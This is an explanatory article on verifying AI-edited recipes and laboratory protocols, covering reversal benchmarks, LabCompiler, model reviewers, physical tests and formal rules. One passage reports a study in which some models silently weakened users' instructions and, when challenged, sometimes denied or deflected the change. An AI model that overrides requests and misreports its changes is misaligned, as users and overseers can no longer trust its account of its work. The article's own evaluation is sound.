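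In response to the attention the paper received, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and a diagnostic tool. The benchmark does not measure a model's overall ability, whether the model completed the task, or whether a user would have been satisfied. The researchers gave the models only simple tools, so the tests do not represent a commercial system built for a particular job. Microsoft adds that such systems can limit the damage with verification loops and specialised software. That is plausible, but the note includes no measurements to support it.

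Nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models as of early December 2026. OpenAI's scores on the benchmark rose over 16 months from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, so current models probably lose much less than 25%.

### A perfect score for an unsafe recipe

Suppose a model halves the chilli recipe and also halves the boiling time, from 30 minutes to 15. The FDA advises boiling kidney beans for at least 30 minutes. When the model doubles the recipe again, the time returns to 30 minutes, so the final text matches the original and scores 1.00.

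Laban and colleagues assume that errors rarely cancel in this way, because a model's mistakes are partly random. This is reasonable for slips such as a garbled number, but less so for a misconception, such as the idea that cooking times scale with quantities, because the model can apply it both when making the edit and when reversing it. They acknowledge that a high score doesn't guarantee a good first edit.

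A model can also remove the boil completely and still pass. Deleted text normally can't be recovered, so the benchmark's designers often have the model save the necessary information in a separate file. For the chilli, the first instruction could be to write a slow-cooker version and save any stovetop steps in a file called "stovetop notes". The model moves the boil into the notes, then puts it back when told to restore the stovetop version. The score is again perfect, but anyone who cooked from the slow-cooker version in between could have been poisoned.

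A safe edit might even score lower. An editor that replaced the dried beans with canned ones would have solved the problem, but it would lose marks if it later converted the cans back into 450 g of dried beans instead of 500 g. Reversal is therefore a sensible check for edits that should preserve everything, such as converting grams to ounces or rearranging a protocol into a table, but a poor one for edits that are supposed to change how the food is cooked.

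### How LabCompiler prepares a protocol for checking

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LabCompiler*, describe a system for laboratories where machines and people share the work. A robot can't guess what "add some buffer" means, so the system has to turn an imperfect written protocol into precise instructions. It does this in four stages:

1. **Diagnose and repair.** A language model looks for faults, such as a missing step or an unsuitable temperature, and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. The system compares the result with the protocol it received, to check that the repair solved the problem and left the rest alone. If the repair fails this check, the model tries again, up to 12 times.
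2. **Describe each operation.** The model records the materials, amounts and conditions, the earlier operations that this one depends on, and the sentence it came from.
3. **Standardise the actions.** Fixed rules convert these records into 26 types of action, such as moving a liquid or incubating a sample. If 17 wells on a plate contain samples, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers.
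4. **Assign and check the work.** Software groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 devices or to a person. Instructions for a device must respect its limits, and they must also pass a simulation if one is available.

LabCompiler doesn't insert a default value when a protocol leaves out a number. If a gap makes the protocol unusable, the process stops, much as MEDIC's halting rules stop Amazon Pharmacy's system when a dose is missing. LabCompiler also records every repair and the evidence for it, and a scientist can inspect this record.

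The dependencies recorded in the second stage could help check edits. In a record of the original chilli recipe, adding the beans to the sauce would depend on the boil. If someone deleted the boil, that dependency would point to a missing step. As with a HAZOP, this works only if the software starts from the original recipe.

A protocol that passes the first stage receives the label "verified". Li and colleagues explain that the label means the protocol has passed the system's own checks, not that the science is proven correct.

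### Damaged protocols and student mistakes

To test the repairs, the researchers took sound biology protocols and put one error in each. This gave them 2,000 test cases, 500 for each of four types of error. The system had to name the type of error and repair it. Two other language models then compared the repair with the original protocol and scored it from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for the best version of LabCompiler, with the repair scores converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

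| Error | Example | Type named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted step | No step to stop a labelling reaction before washing the cells | 93.8% | 44.4 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount" of buffer instead of 500 µL | 64.2% | 35.3 |
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C | 85.6% | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | Reagents for a different number of samples than the protocol prepares | 66.8% | 72.4 |

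Deleted steps are the closest match to the missing boil and show the largest gap between the two scores. Since a complete repair earns full marks, an average of 44.4 means LabCompiler completely repaired at most 44% of these protocols. It usually detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore the correct one.

The likely reason is that deleting a step also removes the temperature and duration needed to restore it, whereas when two steps contradict each other, one of them often still contains the correct number. Another experiment supports this explanation. Letting the system check and revise its work repeatedly, instead of making one attempt, raised the repair score by 10.4 points for contradictions but only 1.7 for deleted steps.

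The marking also gives a system no credit for noticing a missing time and asking a scientist for it. An unresolved fault scores 0 on repair, the same as if the system had noticed nothing. In a kitchen or a laboratory, asking would be much more useful than guessing.

The researchers also collected 259 real errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Biologists identified and corrected these errors, which fall into the same four types. LabCompiler named the type correctly in 76.8% of cases and scored 55.5 for repair. Its averages on the artificial errors were almost the same, at 77.6% and 54.0, which suggests that those errors represented real ones reasonably well.

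Much of LabCompiler's advantage came from practice before the test. Its best version compared its repairs of 400 other damaged protocols with the correct versions and stored general lessons from them. Without those lessons, its average repair score on the artificial errors was 46.9, about the same as the 46.8 scored by a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. LabCompiler uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 35.9 on its own. The lessons also raised LabCompiler's score on the students' errors from 45.8 to 55.5.

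Every protocol in these tests contained an error, so the results don't show how often LabCompiler would "repair" a correct one. A laboratory would need to know this before relying on LabCompiler. Experts also marked 30% of the answers, and their average scores were within two points of the models'. However, averages can agree even when the marks for individual repairs differ. The study included no laboratory experiments, so we don't yet know whether the repaired protocols work.

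LabCompiler's task was also harder than checking an edit, because it had only the damaged text. A person who has both versions of the chilli recipe can find the missing boiling step in seconds, but still has to decide whether it matters.

### Five checks on one edit

The table applies five checks to the slow-cooker recipe, in which the editor has removed the 30-minute boil and kept the dried beans.

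| Check | Does it catch the missing boil? | What it depends on | What else it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked-up list of changes | It shows the deleted line | A reader who knows why the line was there | Any change in wording or amounts |
| Reversal | No, if the model can put the boil back | Errors that survive the return trip | Lost or garbled content |
| Second model | Perhaps | Recalling the toxin and applying that knowledge | Hazards for which nobody has written a rule |
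| Formal rule | Yes | A rule for kidney beans, and software that recognises them | Any breach of a limit already in the rules |
| Physical test | Yes, if the cook compares the temperature with the limit for beans | Measuring the right thing before anyone eats | Weak equipment or ingredients that differ from the text |

### Who writes the list of changes

Ordinary software, such as a word processor, can compare two texts and mark every difference, but there may be too many marks to be useful. If the editor has rewritten the whole recipe, nearly every line will be marked, and a deleted boiling step is easy to overlook. The check works much better if the editor changes only the necessary lines.

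A list written by the editing model is easier to read but may be incomplete. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 business requests, such as drafting an HR policy or payment terms, and counted how often the models weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

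These were business requests, so the rates may be different for recipes. In food, the same behaviour could sometimes protect people, such as by keeping all the salt in a sauerkraut recipe. But a user who had asked for half the salt would believe they had got it, which matters to someone with high blood pressure. Asking the model afterwards only partly solves the problem. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' overrides. In about three-quarters of cases, the model admitted to substituting its own judgment. In a fifth, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

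### A second model as the reviewer

Nelson and Wright proposed using a second model to check GPT-4's hospital guidelines for omissions. Evidence from other kinds of document is mixed. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well the final documents matched the originals, and compared its ratings with scores from their specialised software. When the two documents were of similar length, so that nothing obvious was missing, GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the software's scores. Models used as judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

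GPT 5.4 was nevertheless the best of the general methods the researchers tried, and BERTScore, which the Bath study used, was the worst. The researchers rejected the GPT 5.4 ratings partly because they cost several dollars per thousand. The total becomes significant for a benchmark that needs many ratings, but a cook would pay less than a cent for one.

An overall rating is also a vague task. A reviewer could instead ask the second model a narrower question, such as what each deleted step did and whether the new version still does it. That would point the model to the boil, but it would still need to recall the toxin, and a model similar to the editor might lack the same knowledge.

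A reviewer can also make good work worse. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) added a verification step, called Jev, to AI agents working on spreadsheets. Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered that of GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. Four other models also did worse. In one case, Jev rejected a correct spreadsheet because of cells that were supposed to be blank.

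Recipes differ from spreadsheets, but the risk is similar if the editor has to obey the reviewer. Showing the reviewer's objection to the user, who can look it up, is safer than letting it trigger another automatic rewrite.

### Measuring the food

A thermometer in the slow cooker might read 75°C after several hours. This would expose the problem despite any assurance in the recipe that the cooker gets hot enough. The cook has to compare the reading with the minimum temperature for beans, though, because 75°C is hot enough for minced beef.

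Physical tests can also find faults that no comparison of texts would detect, even when the recipe is correct. Water boils at about 93°C in a town 2,000 metres above sea level, so a cook there could boil the beans for the instructed 30 minutes without reaching the 100°C that the advice assumes. For pickles, the corresponding test is a pH reading of 4.6 or below, and the cook has to measure the vegetables as well as the liquid.

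The drawback is that this check comes late. A cook who takes the temperature at the end of the day has already spent eight hours making chilli that has to be thrown away. Heating plain water in the slow cooker beforehand would show what temperature it can reach, without wasting any food. In a laboratory, testing whether a scaled-up reaction overheats could itself cause the accident, so the other checks have to come first.

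### A rule covers only what somebody wrote down

A formal rule for the chilli could read:

IF the recipe contains dried kidney beans, THEN they must boil at 100°C for at least 30 minutes before they go into a slow cooker.

Software that applies this rule would always reject the slow-cooker recipe. It would also reject the halved recipe with its 15-minute boil, which passed the reversal test. It would accept canned beans without an unnecessary warning. Of the five checks, only this one gives a dependable answer before cooking without requiring the user to know about the toxin.

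But somebody had to know about the toxin to write the rule. The software also has to recognise the ingredient, so a recipe that calls the beans "rajma", their Hindi name, would pass unless the rule's author had included that word. The rule has no condition about soaking, so a recipe with a much shorter soak would pass too. Adding that condition is easy once someone notices it is missing.

LabCompiler's rules have similar limits. One of its centrifuges accepts speeds from 100 to 3,000 revolutions per minute, so the device check would stop an instruction to spin a sample at 5,000. If an editor accidentally changed 3,000 to 300, the instruction would pass, because the range describes what the machine can do, not what the sample needs. A scientist could add a minimum speed for that sample if they knew it.

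At Texas Tech, a rule that blocked any batch over 100 milligrams would have stopped the students' 10-gram plan. A programmer could have written the rule quickly, but only after getting the limit from the professors. Before the outbreak, probably nobody could have supplied a rule about the filler in the phenytoin capsules.
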